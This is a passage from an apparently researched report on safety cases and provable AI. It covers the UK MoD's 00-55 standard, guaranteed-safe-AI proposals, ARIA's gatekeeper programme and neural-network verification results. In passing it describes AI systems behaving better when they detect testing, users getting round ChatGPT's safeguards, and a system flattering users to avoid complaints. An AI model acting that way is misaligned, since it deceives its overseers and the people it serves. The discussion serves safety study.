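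The techniques come from an open standard. Before signing the contract, the supplier proposes a standard, and the person accountable for safety at the ministry agrees to it. The ministry has already approved three and written instructions for using them. It prefers IEC 61508, the general standard with the four safety integrity levels. The others are the civil aviation standards for software (DO-178B and DO-178C) and for electronic hardware (DO-254), each used with a further guide to developing aircraft systems. A supplier that follows the instructions for one of these needs no separate evaluation of its choice. The supplier can propose another standard, but an independent evaluator must then examine how well it would meet the six objectives.

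Formal methods can return by this route, because IEC 61508 recommends them at SIL4. Developers building a modern SHOLIS might use proof or might justify something else.

Despite this flexibility, the 2026 code returns to the 1991 view that the way a supplier builds software matters. It warns against relying on testing alone and describes a rigorous development process as the "only viable method" of mitigating hazards from software bugs, with more rigour for more serious hazards. The ministry no longer tries to write its own method, however, and there is currently no specifically military standard for developing software.

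The rules about checking are also stricter. A body independent of the developer, with expertise in software safety, must evaluate the software against both 00-55 and the agreed open standard. The evaluator considers whether the supplier has found the software that contributes to hazards, whether the development was rigorous enough, and whether the evidence supports the claims. Any document the supplier cites as evidence should be available for inspection, though this doesn't ensure that the evaluator will read it.

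The code identifies the two requirements that projects most often overlook before signing a contract: agreement on the open standard and agreement on the extent and depth of the evidence. If nobody settles the second, the evidence is likely to be poor or missing. This is probably because, once a supplier has a fixed price, every extra analysis comes out of its profit, and the ministry has no agreed list to point to. Contractors had trouble pricing such work in the 1991 trials of 00-56, and thirty-five years later buyers still put off deciding how much evidence they want.

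The general safety standard has become more detailed as well. The Ministry of Defence's 2023 guidance on 00-56 has 15 annexes, with templates for the main documents and a matrix of about 24 pages for recording which clauses apply to a contract. Some of this detail is unavoidable because the standard covers everything from winches to warships. But Kelly had warned that people can become absorbed in answering a standard clause by clause and forget to make a convincing argument about their particular system. A goal-based standard with enough templates can produce the same box-ticking as a prescriptive one.

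### Goals for everyone, a method for each contract

The ministry now sets goals for all contracts and agrees on a method with the supplier for each one before work begins. This restores much of what inspectors lost in 2004, because once both sides have agreed to use IEC 61508 at a particular level, an inspector can check whether the supplier did what that level requires. Suppliers keep most of the freedom they gained, since they can propose a standard their engineers already know. The safety case must still connect the software to the real hazard, which no list of programming techniques can do. If proof is clearly worthwhile for a particular purchase, the ministry can negotiate for it in that contract without requiring it in all of them.

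The timing of the agreement may therefore matter more than who chooses the method, as the contrast between SHOLIS and Sizewell B suggested. A purely goal-based rule makes late surprises more likely, because supplier and buyer can have different ideas of "compelling" for years and find out only when the safety case arrives.

But the arrangement relies on other industries having written good standards to borrow. They have done so for conventional software, after decades of work, but there is less to borrow for the sixth objective, on adaptive behaviour. All three approved standards come from conventional engineering, the approved edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the 2026 code doesn't name any standard written for systems that keep changing in use. A supplier of such a system would have to propose its own method and persuade an evaluator who had few examples to compare it with. For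 that objective, the ministry is roughly where it was in 2005, with a reasonable goal and very little guidance on how to meet it.

A regulator that required safety cases for advanced AI models would start from a similar position. The British experience suggests that it should decide what counts as good evidence before the first safety cases arrive. It could agree the methods and the depth of evidence with each developer before training begins, publish the agreements so that later developers can copy them, and pay for evaluators who can do more than read the argument. The evaluators would also need access to the model itself, to check that the safeguards described in the safety case exist.

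## Guaranteed safe AI and the British programme that pursued it

A safety case is an argument, and people can disagree about whether it is good enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI back the argument with a numerical upper limit on the chance of harm, and with a derivation of that limit that others can check. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers. David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, also designed a £59 million British programme to build AI systems with such guarantees, but the programme has since changed direction.

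Dalrymple and colleagues have other reasons for wanting more than tests, besides the difficulty of measuring rare failures. An AI system, unlike a wind alarm, might detect that it is being tested and behave better than it will later. People will also attack it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. The comparison supports modelling more than it supports proof, because bridge engineers mostly rely on calculations with generous safety margins.

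### A model, a specification and a verifier

Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance an electricity grid, matching the power that generators supply to the power that customers use. To count as guaranteed safe, the system needs:

1. *A world model.* Engineers, probably with help from other AI systems, describe mathematically what would follow from anything the controller might do. The description covers how power lines heat up, how quickly generators respond and how demand changes with the weather.
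2. *A safety specification.* Society decides what risk is acceptable, and experts turn the decision into a statement about the world model. For example, the chance that the controller cuts off a hospital in the next hour must be at most one in a million.
3. *A verifier.* A program confirms that the controller, acting in the world that the model describes, meets the specification. An AI system that nobody trusts can do the hard work of finding a proof, because a few hundred lines of simple code are enough to check it.

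The proofs for SHOLIS, the helicopter system, were about the program's inputs (sensor readings) and outputs (alarms). A world model lets the specification refer to what happens afterwards, such as whether the hospital keeps its power.

The model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. If engineers know how often a type of generator breaks down, they can use a probability. But nobody can predict exactly when millions of people will switch on their kettles. The model could therefore let demand take any value within a wide range, and the proof would have to hold for every value. The engineers then don't have to model human psychology. But the wider they make the range, the more spare capacity the controller has to keep, and if the range is wide enough, no controller could meet the specification.

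Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives both ends of each scale and one grade in between.

| Part | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
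| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for a person to read and check |

A developer can mix grades within one system, for instance by using a stricter model for the sensors than for the customers.

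Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier of grade 8 or above. Grade 8 is testing with a formula for how much remains uncovered, and the verifier gives a firm upper limit on the probability of failure only at grade 9. Their formal definition is looser still, since it also admits estimates that only approach the right answer as computing power grows. The British programme planned to accept grade 7, at which the search would eventually cover every input, but with no known time limit.

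"Guaranteed" therefore includes methods that the officials who wrote the 1991 standard would not have called proof. A law requiring "guaranteed safe AI" would have to specify a grade for each part, just as a law requiring "formal methods" would have to specify how much rigour. Otherwise a developer could combine an excellent proof with a world model that nobody had audited.

### Proof as the only path

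Eight months earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made the stronger claim, in *Provably safe systems*, that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect AGI to surpass the best human experts in fields such as hacking. But however intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. People can also check proofs easily, so they don't have to trust the system that wrote them. Tegmark and Omohundro think a hostile AGI will very probably find a weakness in a system that nobody has proved safe.

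In their plan, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI systems would then rewrite those algorithms as conventional code with a proof attached. They doubt that anyone could easily verify a language model itself, because its inner workings are too messy. Computer chips would run only code that came with a proof. Terrorists who wanted to use AI to design and spread a virus would have to get past a proof requirement at every stage, including the design software, the data centre, the drones and the machine that makes the DNA.

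The claim about impossibility is true, but it applies only to formal statements. A proof that nobody can log in without a password covers only the ways of logging in that the model of the system describes. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to the hardware, which would shrink the trusted base.

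A system can also be safe even if nobody can prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, and distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to expect safety. "The only path" is therefore best read as a claim about confidence. The 2024 paper is more cautious even about that claim. It recommends a range of methods, including ordinary testing, and says there may be other ways to reach a quantitative guarantee. For instance, researchers might extract a readable program from a neural network and prove its safety directly, without a separate world model.

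### What the policy proposals would require

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal comes closest to the 1991 rule. They compare it to drug approval, where a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a medicine, but they would automate the enforcement. The law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to make sure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance. The Hebrides project showed that a supplier could negotiate with the Ministry of Defence, but automated enforcement would leave no room for negotiation. The hardware could check only whether a proof is valid, so people would still have to judge whether the required theorem was the right one.

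*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would give proof a different role, as a way to earn an exemption from a general ban. Chapter 8 of the essay sets out a way to prevent anyone from building AGI. Under a related plan in the essay, an international agency would limit the computation that AI developers could use. The agency could raise the limit if it judged this safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees".

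Russell wants AI safety requirements to set a numerical limit on risk. Russell's statement to the US Senate put the onus on developers to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. A newspaper column by Koch reports a more specific version, under which developers would have to show before deployment that the risk of losing control was below a defined threshold. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if society accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable annual chance of human extinction would be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

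Multiplying those figures gives a present risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. The interview also quotes AI company leaders who put the chance of catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, without specifying a period. If they meant the next decade, the gap would be at least ten times Russell's figure. The numbers are clearly illustrative, and Koch quotes Russell's figure for a meltdown as one in a million. But even the looser end of Russell's range is far stricter than one failure in 10,000 demands, the highest reliability that Britain's nuclear regulator lets anyone claim for a computer-based safety system.

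A regulator that also cared about smaller accidents would need more than a single limit on extinction risk. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest a curve that gives the tolerable yearly frequency of accidents of each size. They would accept theory, experiments or both as support, so they would allow proof but not require it.

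Other proposals would require approval before release without specifying a method or a number. Khanna (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, called for a federal agency that would certify in advance that developers could contain their models, with criminal penalties for releasing a model without a certificate. In the same month, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), Russell argued that AI should go through certification as aircraft do, even if it takes more than a year. He was criticising a plan by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. A developer could offer a proof as evidence under any of these schemes, but would not have to.

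No proposal for compulsory proof, or for a numerical limit like Russell's, seems to have become a bill by early December 2026. Anthropic did circulate a draft US bill. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model put at least 50 people at risk of imminent death or serious harm, or threatened at least $1 billion of damage to property. Somebody would therefore have to establish that the danger was large before a model could be blocked, whereas Russell would make the developer show that it was small before release. In late November, Rubenstein's *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) was still urging US states to protect their citizens unless Congress acted.

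### A one-in-a-million proof and a 1% doubt

A numerical limit raises a problem that a plain requirement for proof can hide. A verifier calculates the chance of harm on the assumption that the world model is right, meaning that whatever really happens stays within the possibilities the model allows. The public cares about the chance of harm, full stop. The two are related as follows:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, given that the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

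Suppose the verifier certifies that the first term is at most one in a million, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The total is 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about one in 100. Anyone who read only the certificate would think the limit was 10,000 times stricter than the evidence supports. Improving the proof to one in a billion would reduce the total only to 0.010000001, while halving the doubt about the model would nearly halve it.

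This total is a worst case, since a controller with a faulty model may still do no harm. But to claim a figure below one in 100, the developer needs evidence from outside the proof about what happens when the model is wrong.

The 1% is also hard to justify. The rule that gave 3/T for a failure-free run gives 3/n for n models that all turn out to be right. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 models of some type are wrong, engineers would need about 300 comparable models that people had used and found correct. A claim of one in 100 million would need 300 million such models. In practice the figure would come from expert judgement, and regulators would again have to decide whether they found an argument convincing.

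Dalrymple and colleagues are aware of this and give a formula for a simple case. Suppose an AI system acts in steps, the proof guarantees safety for as long as the model is right, and the chance that the model goes wrong at each step is at most ε. Then the system stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If a grid controller acts once a second and ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees:

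- 99.6% for an hour
- 91.7% for a day
- 7.5% for 30 days

They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This helps only if somebody checks between approvals whether the model still fits the world. Without such a check, 24 consecutive one-hour approvals carry the same risk as one approval for the whole day.

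### Writing down what counts as harm

People can at least agree that blackouts on a grid are bad. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise a much harder example, specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

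A simpler substitute can make matters worse. Suppose the specification counts advice as harmless if few users complain. That may work well until a capable system starts looking for ways to avoid complaints, such as flattering its users. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. The risk grows as the system becomes more capable.

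One reply is to start with properties that are easy to state. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The 2024 paper adds machines that provably can't make the DNA of certain pathogens, and chips that provably work only in permitted places. Such results would be valuable even without a general definition of harm.

Another approach is to specify the whole system instead of each part. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so nobody can fully specify the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians. But engineers can specify that the car must not hit anyone. This works well for cars because a collision is a physical event with a fairly clear definition. Much of the damage that a general-purpose AI agent could do, such as misleading people, is not that kind of event.

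Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the difficulty is not unique to their approach, because most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should aim for. That is fair, but a certificate of one-in-a-million risk depends on getting the statement right, while a developer who claims no guarantee can start with a rough statement and correct it later.

### Modelling people and molecules

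In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) doubts that anyone could prove a real AGI safe. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who is also sceptical, because physicists may revise their theories, which could make a proof irrelevant, and because a provably safe design would probably need an impossible amount of computing power.

The worry about physics seems weaker than the worry about computation. Current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. They take the amount of computation needed more seriously. They call the complexity of models derived from the laws of physics "immense" and propose to build detailed models out of simpler approximate ones.

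Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends on the state of human cells, which has to be measured because nobody can deduce it from physical laws.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The AI systems that worry them most are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans. They argue that if such a system can predict the world well enough to take it over, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible.

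This shows that accurate prediction is possible in some form, but not that people could understand and audit the model making the predictions. Verifying safety is also harder than planning an attack. A verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, including those that exploit whatever the model leaves out, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose one that depends only on things it understands.

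A better reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If a world model of the Nimrod had been published and shown to a mechanic, the mechanic could have crossed out the fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Even a carefully built model will sometimes be wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to check whether events fit the model. If they don't, a backup controller takes over. A self-driving car can't switch off on a motorway, so its backup has to bring it safely to a stop. The backup needs to meet only a short list of essential rules, but under weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

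If the monitor caught 99% of the cases in which the model is wrong, early enough for the backup to prevent any harm, the 1% doubt in the earlier sum would shrink to 0.01%. The overall limit would improve from about one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

But somebody has to justify the 99%, and a monitor can detect only what its sensors report. Readings from a frozen wind sensor could look like steady weather. The backup also has to fail independently of the main system, as at Sizewell B, so it can't rely on the same sensors.

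These replies make guaranteed safe AI look most feasible for a narrow task with clear physical limits and a safe way to stop. Dalrymple's programme started with such tasks, although its goals were much more ambitious.

### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends British public money on high-risk research, published the programme's first thesis in February 2024. A revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. General-purpose AI models would help experts write the world model and would search for proofs. Engineers would also adapt one of the general-purpose models into a controller that was easier to verify, with a backup for when verification failed.

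Dalrymple organised the work around three claims by sceptics:

- Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world. One strand would build modelling tools that specialists in power grids or epidemics could use without being mathematicians.
- A provably safe AI system would not be competitive. The machine learning strand would train a controller with a verified limit on risk that also outperformed uncertified rivals in simulation.
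- Nobody would use such a system. The applications strand would get one into real service.

Dalrymple's technical aim was to show the method working in at least one narrow field. His more ambitious political aim was to create a scientific consensus that powerful AI could be useful inside systems with quantitative guarantees, so that countries and companies might agree to use it only within such systems until the danger had passed.

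Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model to explain why consensus mattered. He supposed that most people expected the safe route to take 30 years and to earn 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI. On those figures nobody would choose it, even if everyone else did. A successful programme might persuade people that it would take 13 years and earn 6%. The model then becomes a stag hunt, in which each player is willing to take the safe route as long as the others do.

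A return of 6% still means giving up 94% of the profits for more than a decade. Players would accept that only if they thought unrestricted AI was very dangerous, and those who doubted the danger would want much better terms. The plan therefore depended on both agreement about the risk and a successful demonstration. ARIA could fund the demonstration but could not require anyone to copy it.

### Why ARIA changed the plan

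ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning strand. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It issued the call for the main award in June 2025 (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025) and cancelled the strand five months later.

Dalrymple gave the reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA was also more likely than not to reject every applicant. When Dalrymple mentioned this to colleagues, the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop right away.

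ARIA then changed the applications strand too. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as power grids, in favour of cybersecurity. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, including one for which researchers interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. This made sense if developers might keep the most dangerous AI off the open market, but rapid progress had, in ARIA's words, falsified that hypothesis.

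Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis from May 2026, Ammann reports that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper "has become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million has gone to an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce verified software.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control once made over dedicated wires now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its engineers put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter that carried a crew, and the components withstood sustained attack by expert testers.

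Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, the remaining risk will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Ammann says work is also still needed to give whoever receives a proof good reason to believe that it is about the system on sale, a problem familiar from the VIPER chip.

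### What follows for a mandate

ARIA's change of plan is weak evidence about whether guaranteed safe AI can work. The agency cancelled the machine learning strand because ordinary AI models were improving quickly. Nobody had yet tried to carry out the strand, or built a gatekeeper that failed. The move to cybersecurity does not show that power grids were too hard to model, since ARIA's stated reasons were the urgency of the threat and the faster feedback that software provides. Software is also easier to specify than most of the physical world, which may have made the choice more attractive.

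The change is better evidence about politics and timing. The people running the programme had strong reasons to want a consensus on gatekeepers, and they came to think it was unlikely to form in time. Dalrymple's plan allowed up to 15 years to make powerful AI safe to use without restrictions. Faster AI progress makes proofs easier to find, but it leaves less time to write world models, settle specifications and negotiate treaties. AI systems can help with the modelling, but they can't negotiate treaties for unwilling governments.

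A government can impose a mandate without consensus, as the Ministry of Defence did in 1991 when it overrode its suppliers. But the ministry was the customer, and a supplier that refused could lose the contract. A country that demanded proofs from AI developers would have no such leverage over a foreign company that published its model for anyone to download. ARIA's falsified hypothesis therefore matters more for a mandate than the fate of the £18 million. Tegmark and Omohundro's chips are meant to solve this problem, but they would need the cooperation of every major chip maker and would not affect chips already in use.

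A much narrower mandate looks more practical. A government could require machine-checked proofs for the firewalls that protect its power stations, since it decides what those stations may install. This would make one type of attack harder, regardless of who launched it or which model they used, but it would not make any AI system safer.

ARIA's current work could also supply some of the evidence that the 1991 mandate lacked. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and separate testers then attack each verified system. If ARIA published how often the attacks succeeded, and whether the fault lay in the proof, the specification or an assumption about the world, engineers would begin to learn how often verified systems fail despite their proofs. Littlewood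 and Strigini found that this statistic was missing.

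## What can be proved about a trained neural network

A verified firewall protects a power station without any proof about an AI model. Most other proposals for provable AI eventually need a proof about the model itself, and a trained model is very different from the code that Praxis verified for SHOLIS.

A neural network is one long calculation. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats this for many layers. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs on a large set of examples are good. In some ways this calculation should be easy to reason about. It has no interrupts or pointers, so it would satisfy several of the rules that suppliers disliked in 1989.

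As the comparison with Sizewell B showed, a trained network has no detailed design to check it against. The SHOLIS engineers could break their work into separate conditions because each procedure had a stated purpose, which no group of parameters in a network has. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), proving properties of a network in a proof assistant is infeasible because networks are so large and lack meaningful components. Researchers have had to write specialised tools instead.

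### Two units and a siren

Suppose someone trains a tiny network to run the wind alarm. It takes the wind reading w and has two internal units called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. After training, the network calculates:

- a = max(0, w − 30)
- b = max(0, w − 40)
- y = a − b

The siren sounds when y is above zero. The property to prove is that it sounds for every reading from 31 to 50.

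A verifier works forwards from the range of inputs. Over this range, a lies between 1 and 20 and b between 0 and 10, so y is at least 1 − 10 = −9 and at most 20. These bounds allow a negative y, so they don't prove the property. But y can never be −9, because the wind would have to be both 31 knots, to make a equal 1, and 50 knots, to make b equal 10. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, says that loose bounds can lead such methods into "stupid mistakes", though the methods work well in practice.

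The verifier can do better by splitting the problem according to whether b is zero:

- If w is 40 or less, b is zero and y = w − 30, which is between 1 and 10.
- If w is above 40, y = (w − 30) − (w − 40), which is always 10.

In both cases y is above zero, so the property holds for every reading in the range, including fractions that no tester would try.

Suppose training had produced y = a − 3b instead. When w is above 40, y = 90 − 2w, which falls below zero once the wind passes 45 knots. At 50 knots, y is −10 and the siren is silent. The verifier reports this reading as a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

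Unit a never needed a split, because w − 30 is positive throughout the range. Each unit whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this growth limited the size of network that general-purpose solvers could handle. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is also NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow.

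Most networks are easier to verify than the worst case. A good verifier splits one unit into cases, recalculates the bounds, and drops any branch in which the property already holds. For large networks, many tools are designed to return "unknown" in some cases.

### Collision avoidance, from days to minutes

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. Because the inputs have physical meanings, an engineer can specify ranges that describe a situation, such as a distant, slow intruder, and state which advisories would be acceptable.

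*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that checked properties of these networks and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. The tool temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits the ReLU into two cases only if it has to. Some properties still took days to check, and the tool never finished checking others.

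Researchers now use 186 of these problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each counterexample is an actual input that breaks the property, though an engineer would still have to judge whether it matters in flight.

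### What the best tool could settle

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
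| Text filters | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the right label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable in a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to an image don't alter its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000–680,000 | Breaches of grid limits stay within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Road-sign readers | 0.9–1.7 million | Slight changes to an image don't alter its label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
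| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | Slight changes to an image don't alter its label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% is weak evidence of how a verifier would do on a network that a company brought to a regulator, because entrants vote on which problems count and the text filters alone supply nearly a third of them. On the networks that read road signs, the winner could not prove a single property and found failures in 36 of 45 cases.

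A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every VGG16 problem, some of which let only one pixel change, but failed to settle 77 of the 200 problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This matters for language models, which are also transformers. Transformers contain several kinds of operation that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the people who proposed these problems had already cut the number of layers to make the problems manageable.

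Another tool, Act, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the set may not expose a verifier that wrongly claims a proof. The organisers penalised Act for ten answers on other networks.

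Act was one of eight tools, out of 13, that gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties and settled 3,108 problems, although its makers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Anyone relying on a verifier's results therefore has to trust the verifier itself. Guaranteed safe AI is supposed to avoid this by having a small, simple program check each proof, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that another program could check. Ladner and colleagues describe that as a longer-term goal.

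Rounding creates another gap, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact while computers round at every step. An input very close to the boundary can therefore pass on one machine and fail on another. SHOLIS had a similar problem with its fixed-point arithmetic.

Leading AI companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their models, so the comparison here uses open models. The largest that *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG16 and 900,000 times as many as the larger of the vision transformers. If a verifier can't settle more than a third of its problems on the small transformers, better hardware alone is unlikely to make it work on models of this size.

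### A hundredth of a millimetre

Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The verifier takes one image and tries to prove that the label stays the same under any slight change to the pixels. The changes covered can be extremely small. In one set of problems, based on a robot's indoor camera, the properties cover movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a robot crossing a room would move outside the proved range almost immediately.

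Developers can train a network so that it is easier to verify, much as Praxis wrote SHOLIS in a language designed for proof. The guarantee then has a price. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks of the same design, trained to label small photographs despite changes to the pixels:

- When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, the network labelled 84% of unaltered photographs correctly. For 66% of all the photographs, the verifier proved that the label would stay correct.
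- With changes of up to 8 steps, those figures fell to 57% and 35%.

A rule that required stronger robustness could therefore leave users with a network that makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Whether the added robustness is worth those mistakes depends on how likely an attack is.

Robustness is also far from what a safety law would require, such as that a model does not deceive its users or help anyone build a weapon. The text filters come closest to this. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. The other deals with medical queries.

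To set up a problem, researchers generate rewordings of a sentence. A language model turns each version into a list of numbers, and the researchers draw the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. The verifier then tries to prove that the filter labels every point in the box correctly. The winning verifier found a counterexample in 61% of the boxes.

That figure is hard to interpret. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A user may also find a rewording that nobody generated and that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The language model that produces the numbers is part of the trusted base too. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the filter recognises the question, and the chatbot could still answer it falsely.

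The Topos Institute slides divide a complete argument into three parts. An environment proof shows that any controller with a certain property keeps its surroundings safe. An embedding proof connects the things people care about, such as the meaning of a sentence, to the numbers that enter and leave the network. A network proof shows that the network handles those numbers as required. The slides list proof assistants as the tool for environment proofs but have only question marks beside the other two. Competition tools work on network proofs, which are only one of the three parts. For deception, the embedding proof would have to connect numbers to what a listener comes to believe, which is at least as hard to define as harmful advice.

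### Controllers that come with a certificate

Engineers can prove more useful properties of a network when it controls a machine whose state can be described by a few measurable quantities. A common method is to train a second network, called a certificate, which marks out a set of states as safe. The verifier then has to prove that every state in the set respects the safety limits and that the controller never moves the machine out of the set.

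Suppose a tank must stay below 100 degrees, and each minute its controller changes the temperature from T to 0.5T + 40. Let the set be all temperatures up to 90, which are all below the limit. From any temperature in the set, the next is at most 0.5 × 90 + 40 = 85, which is also in the set, so a tank that starts at 90 or below never overheats. A proof about one step covers any number of steps, as long as the tank behaves as the formula describes.

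The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, each with two to six quantities to track. The best tools proved six and refuted six. The proposers supply two versions of each certificate, one from after initial training and one from after fine-tuning, so the six refuted certificates are probably the earlier versions. If so, the method is working as it should, because developers can use the verifier's results to guide further training.

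Unlike local robustness, these guarantees cover the whole range of states that engineers have chosen to consider, but they still depend on how the machine is described. For the drone controller in the table, the proposers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, which reduced the trigonometry that verifiers had to handle. The 68 proofs therefore apply to a drone that flies exactly as that network predicts. The power-grid problems have a similar weakness because, according to their proposers, the variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws.

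A regulator could reasonably ask for a certificate of this kind for a learned controller with a few inputs, provided that someone also tests whether the description of the machine matches the real machine. The methods are closest to ready for controllers like these, which are also the part of AI that least worries the proponents of provable AI.

### Language models, one prompt at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce 999 harmless answers and then a harmful one, so a tester who reads a few dozen answers will probably miss the harmful one.

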